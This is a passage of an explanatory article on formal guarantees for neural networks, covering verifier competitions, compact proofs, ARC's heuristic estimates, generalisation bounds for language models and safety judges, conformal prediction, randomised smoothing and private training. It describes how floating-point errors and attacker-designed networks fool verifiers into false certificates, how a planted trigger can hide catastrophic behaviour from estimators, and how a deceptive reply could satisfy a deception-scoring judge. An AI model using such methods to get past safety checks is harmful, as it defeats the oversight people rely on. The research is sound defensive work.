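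Many of the properties are about small changes to a picture, but others concern physical systems. In one group of tasks, the verifier has to prove that a network keeps a simulated drone stable. The drone's movements are described by a second, small network trained to approximate the real equations, so whether the theorem holds for those equations depends on how good the approximation is. In another group, the verifier has to prove that a network's settings for an electricity grid do not break the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerated amount.

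The winner's success rate of 94 per cent doesn't carry over to other networks, because the people who propose tasks try to avoid trivial or hopeless ones. One set of tasks gives a better idea of what a guarantee requires. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers specifically to make their robustness provable, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each picture. One network classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the set, the verifier proved that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to two of the 255 steps of brightness. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the two figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of these pictures correctly, so making robustness provable currently reduces accuracy a lot. Randomised smoothing,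 which adds noise to the input, works for larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. One tool that solved 2,637 tasks also gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, vibecheck, which Claude wrote over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University, does not appear on the list of tools with incorrect answers. But while people can check a claim that a property fails by examining the counterexample, a claim that it holds usually comes with no proof that a small kernel could check, so they have to trust all of the verifier's code. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, and some researchers have begun to produce them.

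### Properties that can be written down

The most common property in the competition is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a picture x, for a given limit ε, if it assigns the same label to x and to every picture x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. A person labels x and the verifier only has to show that nearby pictures get the same label, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

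This guarantee is narrow. A network that mistakes a particular pedestrian for a lamp post still counts as robust if it makes the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. A car's camera will almost never take a picture that matches a test picture to within two steps of brightness in every pixel, so a proof about the test pictures covers almost none of what the car will see. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

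Some tasks in the competition use a second network to define more realistic changes to the input. In one task, this network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers only the versions the second network can produce, so checking whether they include the ways people actually slant their digits requires evidence from real handwriting.

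The same difficulty arises with language. The competition task that comes closest to a safety property for a chatbot concerns questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. Its designers rewrote each question in many ways, by changing letters and words and having a language model paraphrase it. They used another network to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the lists for one question. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the right label.

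That is a theorem about points in a box, and how those points relate to questions has to be determined by experiment. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may correspond to a question with a different meaning or to no question at all. The theorem covers only the classifier, which could serve as a filter, and not the language model that would answer the question.

A property such as "does not deceive" is much harder to prove because it has no accepted formal statement. Such a statement would have to specify what a reader would believe after each possible reply, which of those beliefs are false and, on many accounts of deception, whether the system produced them on purpose. None of these is a number that the network outputs. Checking only whether the sentences are true doesn't solve the problem, because a true sentence can mislead and readers of a novel aren't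 deceived by its false sentences.

A developer could instead train a second network to score replies for deception and try to prove that the first network's replies always score low. Even if a verifier could handle networks of that size, the theorem would only be about the scores, and a reply that deceives the reader but scores low would satisfy it. Faster verifiers would therefore not be enough to prove that a language model is honest.

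### Rounding errors

Even a well-specified theorem about a network describes a mathematical function, usually one that uses exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different programs for running the same network add numbers in different orders, so their outputs can differ slightly.

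Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to defeat MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They started with pictures on which it certified a network as robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of less than a millionth of the full brightness range. In many cases this changed the label, although the picture was still within the limit and the verifier had certified that no such picture existed.

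The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 pictures from each of two collections and five ways of running the network. It worked at least once for each of the five ways. The fastest method of calculation, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the successes. An ordinary picture would rarely be so close to the edge, so the attack matters mainly where someone can choose the pictures.

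An attacker who can also design the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard built networks that a second verifier, CROWN, wrongly certified as robust, and they found counterexamples for all five ways of running the networks. A company that relies on such certificates when it accepts networks from strangers could therefore accept one that isn't robust.

One simple way to allow for rounding errors is to prove robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the size of the errors, and that an attacker who designs the network can make them larger. A verifier can instead round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which gives a sound result, but possibly only for one way of running the network. A third option is to restrict the network to widely spaced values, so that rounding to the nearest permitted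 value removes the errors.

Before 2020, Katz and colleagues had already written that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The problem is still not fully solved, although at least one verifier in the 2026 competition, PyRAT, is designed to allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers now settle disputes by running each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to the edge, the answer may still depend on the choice of program.

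### Compact proofs

The verifiers described so far use information about how a network is wired up, but not about how it solves its task. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from a network's numbers which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs, rather than its robustness near a single input.

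Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. Checking every list counts as a proof, but a very long one, and it would soon become impossible with longer lists or a bigger range of numbers.

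A transformer's attention mechanism gives each number in the list a weight and combines the numbers' contributions in proportion to their weights. In these networks, increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the list is 5, 12, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the number with the most weight into its answer.

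The shorter proofs use parts of this explanation. One uses the fact that attention averages the numbers' contributions to show that a network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers. Only the simpler lists then need checking. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers together by assuming the worst about them. The table gives the average accuracy that each kind of proof guarantees. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound.

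| Proof | Length | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick in the last row addresses the same problem that made the interval bounds loose. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing each term separately is quicker, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, even though y can have only one value at a time in the network. If g depends mostly on y, one can average g over z, add that average to f, and bound only the small remainder separately. This takes hardly any extra work and doubles the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

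Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, of which 100 were variants of the shortest kind. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But when they applied the same strategy to different networks, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A better explanation can therefore improve the bound without making the proof longer.

The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation leaves out. This part looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume that all the small errors combine in the worst way. Many tiny effects that would mostly cancel at random can then add up to a large one, as pixel changes do in an adversarial example. In some of the proofs, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no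 short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse in networks with more layers.

Later work has used compact proofs more to judge explanations than to guarantee behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that for networks trained on another mathematical task, a more detailed explanation again gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. It also outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Such a proof loses accuracy wherever several features act on the same unit, and the paper uses the size of this loss to measure how much features interfere with one another.

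Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by pointing to a *circuit*, a small part of the network that seems to produce it, and usually support the explanation with experiments on particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This makes an explanation more trustworthy within that region, although the verifier can still handle only networks of limited size.

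### Estimates in place of proofs

If worst-case assumptions make proofs useless, one could instead assume that errors combine in a typical way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to turn this idea into a method. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. Its basic rule, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) puts it, is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

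Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we want the average of ReLU(x) × ReLU(x). Each factor has an average of ½, so if we assume they are independent, we estimate ¼. Once we notice that the two factors are always equal, the product becomes x² and the estimate rises to ⅓, which is correct. Interval bounds show only that the average is between 0 and 1, but no later discovery could make that false. A heuristic estimate is usually much closer to the truth, but we may have to revise it when we notice a new connection.

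Mathematicians often reason like this about questions they can't settle. For Pólya's conjecture, one might assume that each whole number is as likely to have an even number of prime factors as an odd one, independently of the others. The running total L(n) would then behave like a count of heads minus tails, which keeps becoming positive if the tossing never stops. This correctly suggests that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't prove it, and the assumption isn't strictly true.

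The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such arguments to estimate the probability that a network does something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to calculate this estimate from the network's weights and then train the network to lower it. Unlike testers, developers would not need to find an example of a catastrophic output first.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling. The goal is based on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. According to *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. The algorithm would need an explanation of that structure as an input. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation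 to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm has to use it. ARC's approach therefore differs from compact proofs, which required people to understand the network first.

The first substantial result concerns untrained networks with random weights, in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of such a network when the inputs follow a bell curve.

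A single unit shows why one might do better than sampling. If z follows the standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within about 1 per cent by sampling takes about 21,000 samples. In a network, the input to each unit in a later layer is a sum of many terms, which also approximately follows a bell curve if the layer is wide. ARC's algorithms carry averages, variances and more detailed statistics called *cumulants* from one layer to the next, to correct for the difference between this approximation and the true distribution.

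On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The paper proves that for any fixed number of layers, the algorithms are better than sampling if the layers are wide enough. Their advantage was greater for rarer outputs, which is encouraging because catastrophic outputs should be rare. However, they scale less well with the number of layers than sampling does.

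Random networks are also the easiest case for this approach, because their weights are independent, whereas training makes them depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with the extension to trained networks still to be done. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet".

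Even if ARC succeeds, its estimates for a trained network would be guarantees only if they included a limit on their error. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only when two of its units are on at the same time, and each is on for one input in a million. If we assume the units are independent, we estimate the probability of catastrophe at one in a trillion. But if someone has planted a trigger that switches on both units, the true probability could be one in a million. An explanation of the network that included the trigger would correct the estimate, but if the explanation left it out, we would have no sign that the estimate was wrong.

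## Guarantees from training procedures and random samples

A network verifier has to work through a network's arithmetic, which limits it to small networks. Some theorems instead concern how a network was trained or how its test cases were sampled, so they hold whatever the network has learned. They can cover a language model with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as long as the training or sampling meets their assumptions.

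### Generalisation bounds

A network's error rate on its training examples is not a fair estimate of its error rate on new ones, because training fits the parameters to those examples. The difference between the two rates is called the *generalisation gap*, and a theorem that puts an upper limit on it is called a *generalisation bound*.

The simplest bound starts with a function that somebody chose before seeing any examples. If we draw m examples independently from one distribution, the probability that the function's error rate on them is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mt²). Now let a training program choose among N functions, called *hypotheses*, after seeing the examples. The probability that at least one of the N looks better than it is by more than t is at most N × e^(−2mt²). If we set this equal to a tolerated probability of failure δ and solve for t, we find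 that with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Since the inequality holds for all N hypotheses at once, it holds for whichever one the program chooses, by whatever method.

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each is one of 2^32,000,000 hypotheses, so ln N is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 13.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem is true but doesn't rule out any possible error rate. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

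Developers can avoid the problem by keeping 10,000 examples out of training and testing the finished network on them. N is then 1, and the square root is about 0.012. Such a test is usually the better way to find out how often a network is wrong. Generalisation bounds are useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside, and they may help explain why training on examples works at all.

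### The random-label experiment

One possible explanation was that the number 2^32,000,000 is misleading, because training can in practice reach only a much smaller and simpler set of functions. Chiyuan Zhang and his colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in standard collections of labelled pictures with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might have the label "truck". With the training settings unchanged, the networks still learned to give every training picture its random label. On new pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

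The generalisation gap was therefore 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the network's layout and the number of examples has to allow for a gap that large. It gives the same figure when the labels are correct and the real gap is small, so it can't explain why networks do well on real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) re-examines the experiment and concludes that networks generalise well even though the set of functions that training can reach isn't simple. It also quotes Zhang and his colleagues' finding that *regularisation* (techniques that discourage a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data) is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

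A useful bound has to depend on the particular network that training found. One way to get such a bound is to give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing the examples, with weights that add up to at most 1. If δ is the total failure probability we tolerate and h gets δ × P(h) of it, the same argument as before gives a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln N. It is natural to give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If a computer can reconstruct h from k bits, its weight can be about 2^(−k), and ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69k. With 60,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a description no longer than about 1,700 bits.

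This agrees with the random-label experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits. A network that reproduces all the random labels therefore needs at least about 166,000 bits to describe, except in very rare cases. The square root is at least 1.07, so the bound is correctly vacuous. A network that has learned what frogs look like may have a much shorter description.

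Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first meaningful bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They used a version of the argument called *PAC-Bayes* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It covers a randomised network, which draws its parameters from a distribution around the trained values each time it runs. The penalty is the KL divergence between this distribution and one fixed before training. If the network still works after random changes to its parameters, they don't have to be specified precisely, and the penalty can be small. Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution that gave the lowest bound, extending an idea that Langford and Caruana had tried in 2001 on far smaller networks. Their guarantee applies to the randomised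 network, not the trained network they started from.

### Bounds for language models

During the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a loss bound above that figure is vacuous.

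Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve two problems. The theorem requires the loss to have an upper limit, but it has none because p can be arbitrarily close to 0, so they mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they counted each whole document as one example. With far fewer examples, they needed a very short description of the network. They got one by training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, whose parameters could vary in only a limited number of directions.

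"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" proves the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. The smallest compressed version of GPT-2 has an average loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, and its first choice of token is wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. GPT-2 with ordinary training had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits because the network's description was so much longer.

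A year later, many of the same researchers found a way to count every token as an example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem about sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. Having 1.2 trillion tokens allowed much longer descriptions, so the researchers took Meta's LLaMA2 models as released and only rounded each parameter to two bits. The bound was 4.28 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The larger version predicts text better, but its description is ten times as long, which multiplies the penalty by about √10, or 3.2.

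Counting tokens leads to a weaker claim. The bound limits the average loss on next tokens drawn again after each context already in the data, but it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that it is still informative because most contexts have many plausible continuations, so a network can't do well on newly drawn tokens by memorising the ones in the data. That is a reasonable argument about why networks generalise, but a user's question is usually a new context, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

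Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computing train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) give a sample calculation for this case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They measure loss in nats, and guessing gives a loss of about 11. If describing the model takes three bits per parameter, the description comes to roughly 0.1 nats per training token. Multiplying this figure by 11 gives the largest part of the penalty, about 1.2 nats. Smaller parts raise the penalty to 1.8, and adding the training loss of about 2 brings the total to about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among 45.

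Shorter descriptions would tighten the bound further. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) train a student network on text that the student itself generates from an agreed list of random numbers, while a teacher network picks which of the generated texts to use. Anyone with the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher. Each pick takes very few bits if the two networks already make similar predictions, so the length of the description depends on what the teacher adds, not on the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for language models with a billion parameters, and their bounds improve as networks and training data grow together. The guarantee covers the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead bases its bound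 on the number of internal features a network uses. Its bound for Google's Gemma-2B is much looser, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97 for guessing.

All these bounds concern how well a model predicts text. A network that predicted online medical advice perfectly would have the lowest possible loss but still reproduce the bad advice. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of what a language model writes might be more relevant.

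### Bounds on task accuracy and safety judgements

Two projects from 2026 get closer to what users care about. Both start from an existing language model and describe only the change made by further training, which takes very few bits.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the share of tasks that a language model solves after it has learned from rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Zhu and colleagues first train a strong teacher without restrictions, then train a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, in the extreme case only one. They can do this because the bound depends on how long a description the final network needs, not on the search that produced it. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of standard training. In mathematics, programming,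 general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. The tasks must be drawn independently from one distribution, and the paper excludes environments that change between training and use, such as live online services.

The other project concerns *judges*, language models that decide whether another model's replies are safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapt existing judges to new safety guidelines and bound how often the adapted judge is wrong. Their shortest adaptation of one judge takes 80 bits: a two-bit number for each of its 32 layers and one 16-bit number that sets the scale of the others. With 10,000 labelled replies, the formula for hypotheses with short descriptions limits the gap for this adaptation to 5.4 percentage points. Lamb and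 colleagues use a formula that gives a tighter bound, and they don't have to set aside any labelled replies for testing.

This guarantee holds only if the original judge doesn't depend on the labelled replies, so its developer must not have already trained it on them. The model that writes the replies, its instructions and the distribution of users' prompts must also stay the same after certification. The sample may include attacks, but if attackers later find a method that was rare in the sample, the distribution has changed. The judge is "wrong" when it disagrees with the labels, so the bound doesn't count any kind of harm that the labellers overlooked.

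### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a network give a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, rather than limiting how often the network is wrong. The method works with any network, including one that nobody understands.

Suppose a network identifies birds in photographs by giving each species a probability, and we want to use those probabilities to make lists of species that contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. We first need 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. We score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right species, so a high score means a bad prediction. We then sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the list for a new photograph contains every species with a probability of at least 0.2, because 1 minus that probability is at most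 0.8.

The proof assumes only that the 99 photographs and the new one are *exchangeable*. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so all 100! orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If we break ties at random, the score of the new photograph's right species is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100. The right species is on the list whenever this score is no higher than the threshold. That happens if the score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. For n calibration cases and an error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up.

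The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is. If the network's outputs were random, the lists would still contain the right species 90 per cent of the time, but they would include most species.

The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new photographs. For a particular set of 99, the true coverage may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

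A more serious problem is that averaging over new cases can hide poor coverage for some groups. Suppose 90 per cent of a clinic's patients have light skin, and the lists of possible diagnoses contain the right one for 95 per cent of them. The overall guarantee of 90 per cent then holds even if the lists contain the right diagnosis for only 45 per cent of patients with dark skin. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution, but guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes calibrating separately within each class, which gives a guarantee for each class but requires enough calibration cases in every one. It also warns against removing the cases that the network got wrong from the calibration set, because the remaining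 cases would no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

Language models pose another difficulty because nobody can list all their possible replies. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that produce a set of sampled replies or remove passages from a reply. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves a limit on the average loss of a sampled reply if the prompts are exchangeable.

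In ordinary use, the data are often not exchangeable. A user's second question depends on the reply to the first, and users change what they ask as they learn what a system can do. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends versions of the method for dependent or shifting data, including some that update during use. Updating usually requires someone to find out which replies were right. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* cites a theorem that bounds the loss of coverage using a measure of how far the data are from exchangeable. Calculating that bound requires knowing how much future cases will differ from past ones.

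### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee against an attacker who makes small alterations to a picture to mislead a network, which the guarantees so far don't cover. It works on networks too large for a verifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible version of the guarantee for noise that follows a bell curve.

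Let f be any classifier. To classify a picture x, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the class that f gives most often. If f gives that class with probability p, and p is more than ½, then g returns the same class for every picture within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

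The reason is geometric. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who changes x moves the whole cloud. The attack is easiest if f switches class at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. If 99 per cent of the copies are on the near side of such a boundary, it is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half the copies are on the far side. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker would have to move the cloud at least as far, so the argument covers every f, however complicated.

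Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies of the input, and the certificate holds only with high probability. If f gives the same class for 1,000 copies, then by the rule of three p is above 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. If f gives the same class for 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to about 2.0.

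A radius of 1.16 is small for a whole picture. It allows an attacker to change a single pixel value from 0 to 1, or to spread the change evenly over 150,000 pixel values, moving each by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the right class within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the pictures. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at that time. Rotating a photograph slightly usually changes it by much more than 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover such changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes and mentions negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

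Noise can't be added to text in the same way, because adding 0.3 to a word means nothing. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) concludes that the theory has to be reformulated for language. *CluCERT* (2025) describes one substitute for noise, which is to mask words at random. For example, a filter could label a 100-word request as harmful or harmless from only five randomly chosen words, repeat this many times, and take a vote. If an attacker replaces two words, a random choice of five misses both about 90 per cent of the time, which leaves the filter's answer unchanged. The attacker can change at most about 10 per cent of the votes, so if more than 60 per cent were for "harmful", that label still wins.

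If the attacker replaces 20 words, only 32 per cent of the choices miss all of them, and no certificate is possible. A filter given only five words in a hundred will also misjudge many requests that nobody has altered. *CluCERT* tries to improve the trade-off by removing words that matter little to the meaning, and notes that running a large language model so many times for each certificate takes a lot of computation.

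*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to language models that answer questions about pictures, with the noise still added to the picture. Since these models produce sentences and not classes, another program, called an oracle, sorts the answers into classes. The certificate accounts for the oracle's mistakes using a limit on how often it is wrong, which someone has to establish. The paper also shows that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of noisy copies is often enough, with only a small reduction in the radius, which makes the method practical for large models.

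### Differentially private training

Clipping gradients and adding noise during training can ensure differential privacy, which limits how much a network reveals about any one of its training examples. Ordinary training gives no such protection, and language models have repeated passages from their training data word for word.

At each step of ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each example in a batch, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the error on that example. It then adds the gradients together and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Private training *clips* each gradient before adding it, which means shrinking it to a set limit if it is longer. If the limit is 1, one example can change the sum by at most 1, however unusual it is. The program then adds random noise drawn from a bell curve to the sum, large enough to hide a change of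 that size.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and an observer who sees the noisy sum starts out thinking that Alice's record is equally likely to be in the batch or not. The observer's best possible guess is right only about 55 per cent of the time. But training takes many steps, and if Alice's record is in the batch at each of 100 steps and the observer sees all the sums, the best guess is right 89 per cent of the time. In practice, training programs choose batches at random, so each record is used in few steps, and they use large batches, so the noise is small compared with the combined effect of the other examples.

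Bell-curve noise satisfies a slightly weaker definition than the one for Laplace noise, with a small allowance δ for exceeding the factor e^ε. Later processing can't weaken the guarantee, so the guarantee covers everything anyone does with the finished network, including every reply it gives. But the guarantee is weaker when several examples share a secret, as it is for a household in a survey. If ε = 2 and the same phone number appears in ten documents, the limit on the factor is e^20, which is too large to protect anyone.

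### Audits and private language models

The proof assumes that the program clips every gradient and adds the right amount of noise. An *audit* tests this by training a network many times with a certain example and many times without it, then trying to tell the two groups of networks apart. If the claimed ε of 0.2 is correct, no test can be positive more than about 1.2 times as often for one group as for the other, apart from the allowance δ. If a test is positive for 5 per cent of the networks trained with the example and 1 per cent of the others, the ratio is 5, and the true ε must be at least about 1.6.

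In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code for a new training method that seemed about 30 times better than its best competitor. They found, with 99.9999999 per cent confidence, that the code did not satisfy its claimed privacy guarantee. They describe errors in such programs and proofs as "surprisingly common" and very hard to detect. These errors affect the network's replies too little for anyone to notice by reading them.

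An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm it, since a better test might separate the two groups more clearly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that an audit of inputs and outputs alone can't locate an error, because current privacy software chains many different components together. It proposes a tool that also checks the intermediate steps.

Auditors of language models have to choose a test example whose influence they can detect. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited a version of Google's Gemma 2 after private training on a collection of conversations. The researchers used tokens that never occur in those conversations, so any trace of them in the network had to come from the planted example. They leave the search for better test examples to later work, and until someone finds them, an audit that detects little is weak evidence of privacy.

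Private training of this kind protects only the data from the later stage. The network was already trained on a much larger collection of text, which may also contain personal details. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a network private can create a false sense of security. The paper presents a Google language model with a billion parameters that anyone can download. The model was trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. It performs worse than comparable models trained without differential privacy, although its developers expect to narrow the gap.

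### What can void these guarantees

Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction fail under distribution shift. Differential privacy holds regardless of how the data arose, and a smoothing certificate holds for any picture that receives one. But the share of pictures that receive a certificate depends on the collection. It was 49 per cent for ImageNet and could be much lower for pictures from a car's camera in fog.

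A coding error can void any of these guarantees. Smoothing and private training need random numbers with the right distribution, conformal prediction needs calibration cases that the training program never saw, and a generalisation bound needs an accurate count of the bits. People can check whether a program meets each of these requirements, and parts of such programs are short enough for formal verification.

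Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction also limit only average error rates. A judge that is wrong about at most 5 per cent of replies could still be wrong about every reply on one dangerous subject, if that subject makes up less than 5 per cent of replies. A developer can seek a separate guarantee for that subject, but must first think of it and have labelled examples of it.

Smoothing gives a guarantee for each picture, and differential privacy gives one for each training example, but each guarantee covers only one property. A privately trained network can still deceive its users, and a robust classifier can mislabel a picture and every altered version within the certified radius. Combining all four methods wouldn't change this, because none of their theorems defines honesty or harm.

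## What impossibility theorems rule out, and checking each output instead

Some authors conclude from results in logic that nobody could ever guarantee how an AI system will behave. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, even claims that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". It relies on defining AI by its use in domains that nobody can enumerate. But a proof doesn't have to enumerate cases, and Hoare's division proof, for example, covers infinitely many pairs of numbers in a few lines.

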